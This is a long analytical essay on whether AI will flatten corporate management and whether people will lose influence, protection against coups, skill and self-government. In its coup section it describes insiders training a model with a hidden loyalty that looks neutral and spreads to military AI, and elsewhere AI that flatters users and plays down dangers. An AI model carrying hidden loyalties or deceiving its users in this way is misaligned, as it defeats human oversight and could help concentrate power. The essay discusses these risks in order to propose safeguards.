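Companies seldom publish full organisation charts, so Ewens and Giroud (2025), in *Corporate Hierarchy*, used online CVs to infer the layers of hierarchy at more than 3,100 American public companies from how people moved between jobs. If many analysts at a bank become associates but associates hardly ever become analysts, associate is the higher job. If people move between two jobs in both directions, the jobs probably belong to the same layer.

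The study measured AI adoption by the share of a company's job advertisements that asked for AI skills. It covered the 1,491 companies with the necessary data and compared each company with itself over time. A rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with about 6 per cent fewer layers. For a company with 11 layers, which was typical of this group, that is about two-thirds of a layer.

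The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about 12 per cent fewer layers to very slightly more, so the data don't quite rule out no relationship. Three other measures of AI adoption gave similar results with similar uncertainty. A revised version of the paper covers 3,454 companies and puts the average at six layers, down from ten in the earlier version, so the count depends heavily on the method. Ewens and Giroud still find in the revised version that companies flattened their hierarchies after adopting AI.

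Comparing a company with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences, such as its industry, but not the effect of a new chief executive who hires AI specialists and cuts management layers in the same year for separate reasons. The measure also misses companies that bought AI tools for their staff without advertising for specialists. The CV data end in 2023, before firms had AI agents that could work alone for long.

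The same study gives a reason to expect some firms to add managers. After the Covid pandemic began, drug companies had to develop vaccines and meet a surge in demand, and the number of layers in their hierarchies rose by about 4 per cent relative to other companies. If AI lets firms take on harder projects, they may need more people to solve the problems that come up, even if each old project needs fewer.

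*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) covers an earlier period, 2010 to 2018. It measures AI investment by the share of a firm's employees whose CVs showed AI skills, and infers seniority from job titles and descriptions. It excludes technology companies in order to focus on firms that use AI rather than make it.

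Firms that invested more in AI became less top-heavy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI workers was associated with a 1.6 percentage point rise in the share of junior employees, a 0.8 point fall in the share of middle managers and a 0.7 point fall in the share of senior managers. Excluding AI specialists made little difference to these results.

This study gives stronger evidence of cause and effect, because Babina and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the part of each firm's AI investment that depended on the supply of AI-skilled workers, and the results held. That makes it less likely that firms invested in AI because they were already becoming flatter. But most AI at the time made predictions from data, and using it to forecast sales changes a firm much less than giving projects to AI agents.

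Firms that invested in AI tended to grow, so they can end up with more human coordinators even if managers make up a smaller share of their staff. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are middle managers. If the firm grows by a tenth while the managers' share falls from 20 to 19.2 per cent, it will have 211 middle managers.

The pattern for junior staff may since have reversed. Several recent studies find that firms now hire fewer juniors into jobs exposed to generative AI, which would make those firms more top-heavy even if managers' work had not changed. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) warn against blaming AI too quickly. They used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Higher exposure to AI predicted a drop of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, but so did suitability for remote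 work, and jobs exposed to AI also tend to be easy to do from home. Remote work could also confound studies of managers, since it may change how much supervision people need.

### Company announcements and Block's first weeks

News reports describe much faster change. In the *Fortune* article *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, Sharon Goldman (2026) cites a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consulting firm Korn Ferry. About 41 per cent said their companies had trimmed management layers in the past year. The figure shows that such cuts are common, but not that AI caused them, since companies also cut managers when sales fall or after a merger. Goldman adds that the flattening is still far from mainstream and is greatest at companies with advanced technology.

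Fortune (2026) also reports that the average American manager now has 12 direct reports, which leaves at most three hours and twenty minutes for each in a forty-hour week. Meta's AI team has 50 employees per manager, or at most 48 minutes each.

Executives do not always give AI as the reason for job cuts. When Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs in late 2025, it said it wanted to reduce bureaucracy. Months earlier, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained about managers who "want to put their fingerprint on everything", a problem companies can identify and act on without AI.

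Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, cut about a fifth of its staff in 2026 while revenue was at a record. He said most of those who left were "measurers", a group that he said included middle managers, lawyers and internal auditors. The company also had a record number of vacancies in areas that he thought would drive growth. Cloudflare was changing the kind of people it employed, so its total headcount would be a poor guide to how much coordination it still needed.

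Block has made the most direct attempt to replace managers with AI. It dismissed about 4,000 people in February 2026, leaving around 6,000. Munis reports that Block's gross profit for the previous quarter was $2.87 billion, up 24 per cent from a year earlier. That supports Dorsey's statement that he was not cutting staff because the company was in trouble, but Block earned the profit before the cuts, so it doesn't show their effect. The share price rose by about 3 per cent after Dorsey and Botha published their essay, then slipped back.

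By early April Block had worked without those 4,000 people for only five weeks. Dorsey and Botha themselves called this an early stage and wrote that parts of the new structure would "likely break before they work". Five weeks is too short for the most likely kinds of damage to appear. A company can run for months on plans made by its former managers, and a product team without direction may spend a year building the wrong thing. The 40 per cent figure covers all staff, so it doesn't measure how many managers' jobs AI took over.

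### Two trials of AI at work

Randomised trials are better at showing cause, because who gets the AI is random. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran one with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They spent a day developing product ideas for their own part of the business, working either alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without AI.

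People working alone with AI produced ideas about as good as those of pairs working without it. AI also supplied some of the knowledge a colleague from another department would have brought. Technical specialists working without AI tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial specialists commercial ones, but both groups' proposals were more balanced when they used it.

If one person with AI can replace a pair, the firm saves the time the two would have spent explaining things to each other. But the trial covered only the proposal stage. To launch a new detergent, Procter & Gamble would still have to get its factories, lawyers and retailers to agree on a date. Working together also still had some benefit, since pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the very best ideas.

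In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary work over six months by giving a random selection of 7,137 employees at 66 firms an AI assistant built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, those who used it spent about two hours less on email each week. They did not spend noticeably less time in meetings, and the researchers detected no change in their mix of tasks.

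An employee can decide alone to let AI summarise a long email thread, but not to abolish the Monday meeting, because her colleagues will still be there and may settle something that affects her. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that mid-level managers spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync, which he said software can now do. He may be right about the software, but the trial suggests that giving it to individuals won't clear meetings from their calendars, at least within six months.

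The trial used a much weaker assistant than those available now, and it gave that assistant to some employees without changing how the firm worked. Dorsey is trying to change the whole organisation at once, which could remove meetings that no employee could have dropped alone. A fairer test of his plan would give AI to some whole departments and let them redesign their routines.

### Where the managers' work goes

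When a firm loses half its managers, there may be less coordination to do, the remaining managers may be doing all of it, or other employees may have taken it on. The organisation chart would look the same in all three cases. The table describes a hypothetical firm with 10 managers and 100 other staff, where people must agree on 600 matters a week.

| | Before the cuts | Less coordination | Same coordination by fewer people | Coordination pushed onto other staff |
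|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matters to settle each week | 600 | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Managers' hours spent on them | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Other staff's hours spent on them | 200 | 100 | 200 | 350 |

In the last column, each of the other 100 employees spends an extra hour and a half a week on coordination. That adds up to almost four full-time jobs, so the firm has saved much less than the five salaries its accounts show. It may have lost money if the people now chasing approvals are engineers who earn more than the managers did.

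Small firms built around AI are the most likely to need less coordination. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports on research by Kim and Koning, who found that such companies employ about 25 per cent fewer workers than their peers at similar or higher valuations. By Brooks's formula, a start-up with 40 people has 780 pairs of people to coordinate, while one with 30 has 435, or 44 per cent fewer. But these companies may differ from their peers in other ways, and their valuations partly reflect expected future work, which they have not yet had to coordinate.

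The rise to 12 direct reports looks more like fewer people doing the same coordination. AI may be preparing the reports and schedules, so that a manager can settle each matter in half the time, or managers may be working later and listening less. Data on managers' hours and resignations would help distinguish these explanations.

In some early cases of automation, coordination moved to other people. Myers describes a manufacturer's parts division that put its stock control on a computer in 1960. It removed 25 supervisors from its depots and added only three at head office. The shift to head office was proportionally larger across all staff, with 460 jobs cut in the field and 210 created at head office, though these figures include the effects of a later change to the division's accounting. Pinsonneault and Kraemer review a study of 53 American state employment agencies in which work moved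 down the hierarchy instead. Automation freed junior managers from routine tasks, and their superiors then delegated some of their own tasks to them.

Researchers would need records of all employees from before and after a firm removes a layer of management to find out which of these is happening now. Calendars and messages could show how many hours engineers and salespeople spend arranging work with one another. Project records could show how many jobs wait on another team and for how long, and how much work people redo because two teams made incompatible choices. A drop in handovers would suggest less need for coordination if delays did not grow, but if duplicated work increased, it would suggest that people had stopped coordinating things that still needed it.

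Firms should also count the people they hire to replace dismissed managers. A company might dismiss 50 managers and within a year hire 20 "programme leads" and 15 consultants to do similar work. A count by job title would show a cut of 50, although the firm had replaced 35 of them.

Showing that AI was responsible would require comparing similar divisions. A large firm could give them all the same AI tools, then remove a management layer from some this year and from the rest next year, choosing the order at random. Comparing the two groups during the first year would show the effect of removing the layer. To learn how much AI helps, the firm would also need to remove the layer from some divisions without giving them the tools, and few chief executives would agree to that.

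Block could answer part of the question from the records that feed its company world model. It could measure how long its player-coaches spend settling disputes and how often two directly responsible individuals want the same engineers. It could also check whether engineers now spend much of their time on messages that managers used to send.

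## What people would lose in influence and protection against concentrated power

Workers a firm can't easily replace have some say in what it does, because they can leave. Soldiers, tax inspectors and train drivers have the same kind of influence over governments. Rulers and owners need many people to carry out their plans, and those people can refuse, delay, leak or strike. If AI did this work, the people who do it now would lose that influence along with their pay.

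### How being needed gives people power

Suppose a president's illegal plan needs the help of 20 officials, and each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 officials it falls to about 0.6 per cent. If copies of one AI do the work instead, they will probably all decide the same way, so the chance stays close to 95 per cent however many copies the plan needs.

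Real officials protect the public less well than this. The president can pick loyal officials and replace anyone who refuses, and people who see their colleagues obey tend to obey too. But finding a replacement takes time, and each person the president approaches might tell a journalist.

### South Korea, 3 December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to vote martial law down. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts how Colonel Kim Moon-sang delayed the troops' helicopters, which needed his clearance to cross Seoul. He asked what the flight was for, got no clear answer, and refused at 22:46, nineteen minutes after the declaration. He refused three times in all. According to the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, the helicopters had to circle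 before entering the city's airspace. They reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than they otherwise would have, and its members voted to lift martial law at 01:02.

The airborne troops therefore had 82 minutes to stop the vote instead of about two hours. Nobody can know whether the extra time would have been enough, since citizens and lawmakers had also barricaded the entrances. Many others besides Kim slowed things down. The Korea Times (2024) reported that seven military lawyers objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers, and that soldiers sent to the commission stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. The deputy head of the intelligence service didn't act when Yoon phoned and told him to help arrest politicians.

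Needing people also made the operation harder to prepare. The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-geun, testified that Yoon told him by phone to "drag out the people inside", according to The Korea Times (2025), though the former defence minister disputed this. Kwak had received a mission beforehand but, according to Asia Business Daily's *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*, didn't tell his brigade commanders until the day itself because telling them earlier could have caused them problems. He also said he hadn't thought the mission was about martial law.

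Machines could have removed most of these delays. An automatic system might have cleared the helicopters in seconds, and robots would not have stopped to eat. Yoon's allies could have loaded the instructions weeks earlier without any brigade commander wondering what they were for.

That assumes they controlled the machines. Kim only wanted to know why the helicopters were coming, so he didn't have to decide whether martial law was constitutional. A machine could have applied the same rule, probably more consistently than a colonel under pressure. But his superiors would have had to persuade or replace Kim to get around him, whereas anyone with the right password might have changed the machine's rule at once.

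People can also resist in ways that are hard to prove. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told troops to wait on the far side of a bridge, and Won praises him for it. One special prosecutor concluded that he had been passive or had in effect refused his orders, and did not charge him. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that a second special prosecutor later indicted him for helping to send troops in the first place. An officer who stalls can claim to be obeying, but a commander could check a machine's records to see exactly which orders it had not carried out.

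Other people Yoon needed did much of what he asked. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, didn't arrest lawmakers, but he sent police to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed Cho from office because he had carried out orders he knew were unlawful, according to Newsday, and a criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports that the same court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026, and that both he and the prosecution appealed. The threat of prison gives officials a reason to refuse such orders next time. It wouldn't give an AI a reason to refuse, though it might deter the people who build or operate one.

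Dictators have usually found the help they needed. Thousands of people searched farms and guarded trains for Stalin when he took Ukraine's grain, which he could not have done without them. Won acknowledges that people often commit the worst atrocities on orders from the top. A regime that depends on many people also gives many of them jobs and privileges to protect. Being needed gives people the chance to refuse, but whether they do depends on their beliefs and fears.

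### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose this kind of power even if nobody tried to take it from them. They note that states, economies and cultures have all needed people. Governments wanted healthy, educated workers to pay taxes and soldiers to fight. Firms needed staff and customers. Beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people. So institutions had reasons to look after people even when those in charge cared little about them.

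AI would weaken those reasons. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from taxes on people's work. If a tenth of workers went on strike for a year, the government would lose 8 per cent of its revenue. Suppose it later raises £400 billion a year, with only £20 billion from taxes on work and the rest from firms run by AI. The same strike would then cost it 0.5 per cent of its revenue.

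Competition would then push institutions to replace people quickly. Firms would fear faster competitors, and a government might fear that a rival's automated army would react sooner than its own. Leaders who would prefer to keep people involved might conclude that the risk of falling behind is too great.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this implicit protection from explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, which they expect to weaken as well. If households do 60 per cent of the spending in an economy that then grows tenfold, and their own spending only doubles, they can buy twice as much but their share of spending falls to 12 per cent. Firms would then have more reason to please other firms than to please households. Elections could continue, but ministers might rely on AI to write laws they barely understood, and voters might rely on it to explain those laws. A government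 that could survive a general strike would also have less to fear from ignoring an election result.

These losses could reinforce one another. Firms that grew rich from AI could lobby for looser rules, and AI-made films and news could make it seem normal to leave decisions to machines. Both would make it harder for people to slow the change by voting.

Some of this resembles what already happens in oil states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that such states have little reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their labour. It proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But it states that most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two countries instead show that rulers can provide for citizens quite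 generously while giving them little say in government.

People could therefore become powerless without becoming poor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also makes this point, but adds that people can depend on AI without losing power to it. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. A loss of power becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to recover their influence.

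People's influence might also pass to a smaller group before it disappears. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that stage, a government would still need officials, but perhaps only one for every twenty it needed before, and it could choose them for loyalty.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that could develop faster. Past coup leaders needed soldiers to take buildings and officials to keep the state running afterwards. If AI could do both jobs, a handful of people might be able to seize and hold power without that help.

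A head of state could do this openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI loyal to him personally, and could defend each step as a way to save money. Someone at an AI company could do it secretly, by training a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped build later ones, the hidden loyalty might spread to systems the army bought. The leaders of a company or government project could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, break into computers and design weapons before anyone else could respond. The centralisation that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect would leave such a group with fewer headquarters to capture. Tools for confidential agreements could help its members trust one another.

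Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, and governments to require that military AI obey the law. Independent experts would examine models for hidden loyalties, and strong security would stop insiders from tampering with them. Several organisations would have access to the most capable AI, so that no group could gain a large secret lead. Control of military robots would be divided so that no single person could command them all.

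These measures would restore some of the limits that a president faces when he needs colonels to cooperate. Dividing control is probably the most dependable measure, because it works even if nobody can tell what an AI is loyal to. With inspection, someone has to find a loyalty that someone else has worked hard to hide. Wider access to powerful AI would also give more people the chance to steal or misuse it.

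### AI that refuses orders

An AI built to refuse unlawful orders might be a better safeguard than a human official. It would have no career or family to worry about, and if one copy refused, the others would too. In the example of the president's 100 officials, training that cut the AI's chance of helping from 95 per cent to 1 per cent would make it almost as strong a barrier as 100 independent people.

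However, an AI would have to know which orders were unlawful. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law, and Yoon claimed that the government was paralysed. The Constitutional Court took four months to rule against him. An AI in Kim's position would have had to decide within minutes, and one that refused too readily could leave a country defenceless in a real emergency. A few narrow rules would be easier to apply, such as never using force to keep elected members out of parliament.

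A government that controlled the legislature could also change the law to permit its orders before giving them. AI that always followed the law would then enforce unjust laws, while human police might choose not to. Somebody also has to write the AI's rules, and if one company or ministry could change them alone, people would depend on its restraint instead of that of thousands of officials.

### Whether property and votes would still protect people

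People may keep their power even when others no longer need their work. In most democracies, for example, retired people vote in large numbers and governments are careful about cutting their pensions. Property and the vote could protect everyone else in the same way if AI took their jobs.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (Davidson, 2025) makes a similar case against Kulveit and colleagues, whose paper Davidson partly admires. He argues that even if nobody earned wages, the income from AI would go to the humans who owned the capital. Aligned AI could invest their money for them, and if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. If people still had most of the money, they would still decide what culture to pay for. He also suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone capital and let them spend only the returns, so that their income would not depend on a new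 decision to pay them each year.

According to a reply apparently by Kulveit, property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. One of his co-authors adds that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Today's pensioners also have their rights upheld by judges, police and tax officials who expect to retire themselves, an advantage that future pensioners might lack.

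Davidson accepts that most people could lose power, but he thinks a few owners and officials would probably keep it. If alignment is solved, he doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and a handful of companies would compete until none of them controlled anything. He argues that truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders, who would be few enough to reach a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

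A reply apparently written by Kulveit disputes the idea that a few dozen people really control a state. It predicts that governments will align their AI with the institution, and that the people nominally in charge will end up approving what it does. It compares them to the British king, who no longer has any real say over tax money, though it is still collected in his name. Another reader objects to this comparison because English kings did not lose power peacefully. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they remembered what had happened to those two.

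Kulveit's co-authors give other reasons to doubt that leaders would save themselves. Leaders already listen to bad advisers when better ones are available. Some might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and each leader who took that deal would put pressure on the rest. Countries might also agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how to share the gains.

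Some of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do roughly what its developers want and still leave people without power, whereas Davidson thinks such AI would make the problem much less worrying. He also wrote the strongest version of their argument he could, in which many companies sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term dangers because customers prefer it. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

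For most people, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because someone who has lost all influence is not much better off if fifty others have kept theirs. Both sides expect AI to make it possible to govern without most citizens' help, and Davidson accepts that this gives states less reason to serve those citizens.

He is more hopeful about timing. A coup may leave no chance to respond, but people could see a gradual loss happening and use AI to help correct it, so he would leave much of the work until later. However, their means of correcting it would be shrinking at the same time. Strikes, for example, give workers little leverage once employers no longer need them.

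### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues treat the public as onlookers. In their account, every effect of AI makes the next loss of influence easier, and nothing counteracts this. But people have historically fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand protection from AI.

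Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's tradition of workers' rights and social security might soften the loss of jobs, while China's Communist Party could slow AI down or control it tightly. People would lose influence worldwide and permanently only if every country failed to prevent it. Jedlička imagines lasting conflict between people who live off the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

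These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but the examples also support the argument that people would lose influence. The machine-breakers' direct effect was mostly short-lived. The writers could bargain because studios still needed their scripts, and their successors may not have that advantage. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to strengthen the security forces too, so a late revolt might face an army with no soldiers to win over. Resistance therefore has its best chance while employers and governments still depend on the people who resist.

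### What institutions would have to do

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi agrees with Kulveit and colleagues and knows of no good solution. No single institution could take over everything that people do now, while they are still needed, but several could each take over a part.

| What people can do while others need them | What could take its place |
|---|---|
| Refuse an order | Limits on government and military AI that no one office can change alone |
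| Delay it | Waiting periods, and approval from a second body before force is used |
| Leak it | Records that the legislature, courts and outside auditors can read and nobody can alter |
| Strike or withhold taxes | Widely owned capital, and an elected legislature that controls spending on computing power |

In the Korean case, the law could have required the speaker of the Assembly to approve any flight of military robots to the building, and a log of the president's orders could have gone automatically to the courts. Together, these safeguards would have done much of what Kim and the military lawyers did, regardless of who was on duty that night.

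The arrangement would still need someone to enforce it. In 1952, a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's vote to end martial law, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The same safeguard worked in 2024 because enough people accepted the vote as binding. If the president alone commanded the robots, he could ignore a court as easily as the president ignored the Assembly in 1952. Courts and legislatures would need some physical control over the robots, such as keys that a large force would need to operate.

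A country could also keep people in a few posts where refusal matters most, such as air traffic control over the capital or the command of armed units. It would have to pay them and accept slower decisions, much as it does with juries. But this would work only if the machines could not operate without them, and a government at war would be tempted to remove that restriction.

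## What people would lose in skill, self-government and shared achievement

An air traffic controller who is kept on to refuse dangerous flights has to stay good at judging flights, which is hard to do while mostly watching a machine clear them. People could lose such skills even if nobody misused AI. They could also lose the ability to understand and influence the decisions that govern them, achievements they can call their own, and the ties that come from needing one another.

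### Whether people could still judge a plan or take over

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their experience suggests which skills fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. They could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental work such as keeping track of their position or working out what had gone wrong.

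The study's sample of sixteen pilots is small, but its findings may still be relevant to planning, which is almost entirely mental work. Casner told Inside Science that pilots start thinking about other things while the automation is working well, and may then face a situation that neither they nor the computer can easily handle. He said this problem gets worse as the automation becomes more capable.

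The best-known measurement of skill after AI use comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics had begun using AI on some days to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. On days without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 22.4 per cent of examinations, down from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the clinics introduced it.

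*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections to this study. The patients in the two periods differed, Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and two related measures did not fall significantly. The last objection is only half convincing. One of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, also fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, though chance could explain the drop. The other, the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

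A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
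| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. Or perhaps the experienced Norwegians never relied on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Trainees may even benefit from AI: Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with it performed better in later examinations, although the study included only six doctors.

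Finding polyps mostly requires careful looking, so experiments on reasoning are closer to planning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. In the more careful of two such experiments, those given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the last three problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who worked alone throughout.

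The loss was concentrated among the 61 per cent of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had never had AI. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on how much reasoning they still did themselves.

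These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and they probably show missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill. None of these studies tested managers. Planners might lose skill more slowly than people doing fractions, because they have years of experience to draw on. But they would also find the loss harder to notice, because a bad plan for a hospital may take two years to fail. Wernher von Braun kept NASA's engineers building things so that they could judge contractors' work. People who judge AI's plans may similarly need to keep making some of their own.

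A good reply to these concerns is that people and AI together may do much better than people did before, even if the people become less skilled. Suppose human planners produce a dangerous hospital rota one day in 50 and an AI does so one day in 500. Staff who still draw up rotas themselves catch nine in ten of the AI's dangerous ones, while staff who are out of practice catch five in ten. Patients then face a dangerous rota one day in 5,000 with practised staff and one day in 1,000 with unpractised staff. Dangerous rotas are five times rarer when staff stay in practice, but even with unpractised staff they are 20 times rarer than when people plan alone.

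*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes that handing over a skill does no harm if the machine is reliable and people seldom need the skill for anything important. Handing over the rota meets both conditions until the AI stops working for a month. If every hospital used the same AI, none could then borrow a planner from the next town. A country probably needs some people who can still plan a rota, even if most can safely forget how.

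People could keep their planning skills through regular practice. Airlines already have pilots switch off the automation from time to time. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, calls restoring practice the most straightforward remedy in principle. That works for people who once had the skill, but someone who starts work after AI has taken over the planning would have to learn it for the first time, on projects whose outcome didn't depend on her.

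### Whether people could still govern themselves

People who could judge a plan well might still object to having no part in it. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) argues that good results alone do not make a public decision legitimate, in the sense that the state has the right to enforce it. He says people must also be able to take part in the decision-making process and understand it. In his view, algocracy, a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do, threatens legitimacy because it makes both harder.

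Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses. A human storekeeper would shelve books together, but Amazon's system puts each item wherever there is room, and workers find it by following a route the computer gives them. They know the company does this to save space and time, but none of them could run the warehouse without the computer.

Amazon can't fine or imprison its customers, so this may not matter much in a warehouse. Danaher holds a tax authority to a higher standard. He thinks citizens should be able to examine and challenge the factors its system uses to pick out likely tax evaders, though they needn't understand every line of code. The argument therefore applies much better to governments than to firms, where most coordination takes place and which people can usually leave.

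An instrumentalist, who judges a procedure only by its results, would answer that understanding isn't worth much compared with lives. Suppose an AI allocates donated kidneys so well that 100 more patients survive each year, but nobody can follow how it ranks patients. Anyone who insisted on simpler rules would have to defend the 100 extra deaths a year. People already live under decisions they can't follow, such as how a central bank sets interest rates. Human decisions aren't always fairer, either. Danaher cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who argues that limiting officials' discretion can protect minorities from the officials' unconscious bias.

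Danaher takes these benefits seriously and does not want to dismantle the systems that provide them. But he points out that if only results mattered, a court could mistreat witnesses whenever doing so produced more accurate verdicts. He accepts that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise to reduce where possible. He would weigh results against participation, so saving enough lives could justify some loss of understanding.

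The instrumentalist also needs someone to decide what counts as a good result. An AI allocating kidneys to save the most lives would choose some different patients from one allocating them to add the most years of life. Citizens could choose between those goals without following the calculations, then compare the results with another region's and replace the system if it did badly. They would still govern themselves to a considerable extent. But a man who was refused a kidney couldn't check whether the system had treated him properly, which is the sort of case Danaher has in mind.

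Danaher doubts that human reviewers would solve this, because ordinary people would depend on a few experts to explain the algorithms, and power would shift to those experts. He also considers giving everyone their own AI assistant. But in the human-computer chess teams of the time, strong human players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine. If the same is true of AI assistants, citizens might end up deferring to them.

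AI can now explain a decision in ordinary language and answer questions about it, which the systems Danaher wrote about mostly couldn't do. That weakens his argument, though a convincing explanation may not give the real reason for the decision. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* adds that the people responsible for such systems disappear behind an "algorithmic curtain". An applicant can at least argue with a clerk at a counter, even if the clerk understands the rules no better than the applicant does.

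### Whether effort would keep its point

A planner whose railway opens on time has less to be proud of if an AI drew up the plan. Danaher and another philosopher, Sven Nyholm, call this an achievement gap. *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* (Scripter, 2024) sets out their account, in which an achievement is greater if the result is valuable and if the person did a lot to bring it about, put time or effort into it, and acted voluntarily. Automation tends to weaken all of these except voluntariness. A coordinator who only passes on an AI's instructions does something less valuable and less difficult, and contributes less to how the project turns out.

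Scripter agrees that some achievements will disappear, but argues that there won't necessarily be fewer overall. If AI helps a rural doctor diagnose cancer as well as a specialist at a famous hospital, the specialist loses some distinction, but the doctor can save patients who would have died. AI may also free people for other difficult work. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had taken over hard, tedious calculations, so economists now spent that time on more interesting and equally demanding questions.

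The same could happen with coordination. A nurse who could never have organised a vaccination campaign across three countries on her own might manage it with AI agents to handle the permits, lorries and refrigerators. She might achieve more than most professional planners do now.

This reply depends on people still having difficult work to do. Scripter imagines a healer who cures every illness with a touch, and accepts that her cures would hardly count as achievements. He thinks doctors with AI are far from her position, at least in the near and middle term, because the rest of their work remains hard. But if AI could do the rest too, the nurse would only have to ask for a campaign, which would make her much more like the healer.

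In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom imagines the extreme case, a world where AI can do everything practical better than people can. People there don't need to work and may wonder why they should make an effort at all. One answer Bostrom considers is that they could set themselves artificial goals, as players do in games.

Games suggest that people can keep putting effort into something machines do better, though not everyone will. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost to the AI system AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, saying that even the top human player could no longer be the best. But people still play Go and chess. Danaher notes that chess is a test of human ability, so a stronger computer doesn't make it pointless, just as people still run even though cars are faster.

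But people value some efforts for their results. A medical team may work for years on a cure and enjoy the difficulty, but if an AI could provide the cure tomorrow, the team couldn't ask patients to wait while it looked for its own. The team could still solve the puzzle afterwards as a hobby. Like winning a difficult game, that would be a real achievement, but nobody's life would depend on it.

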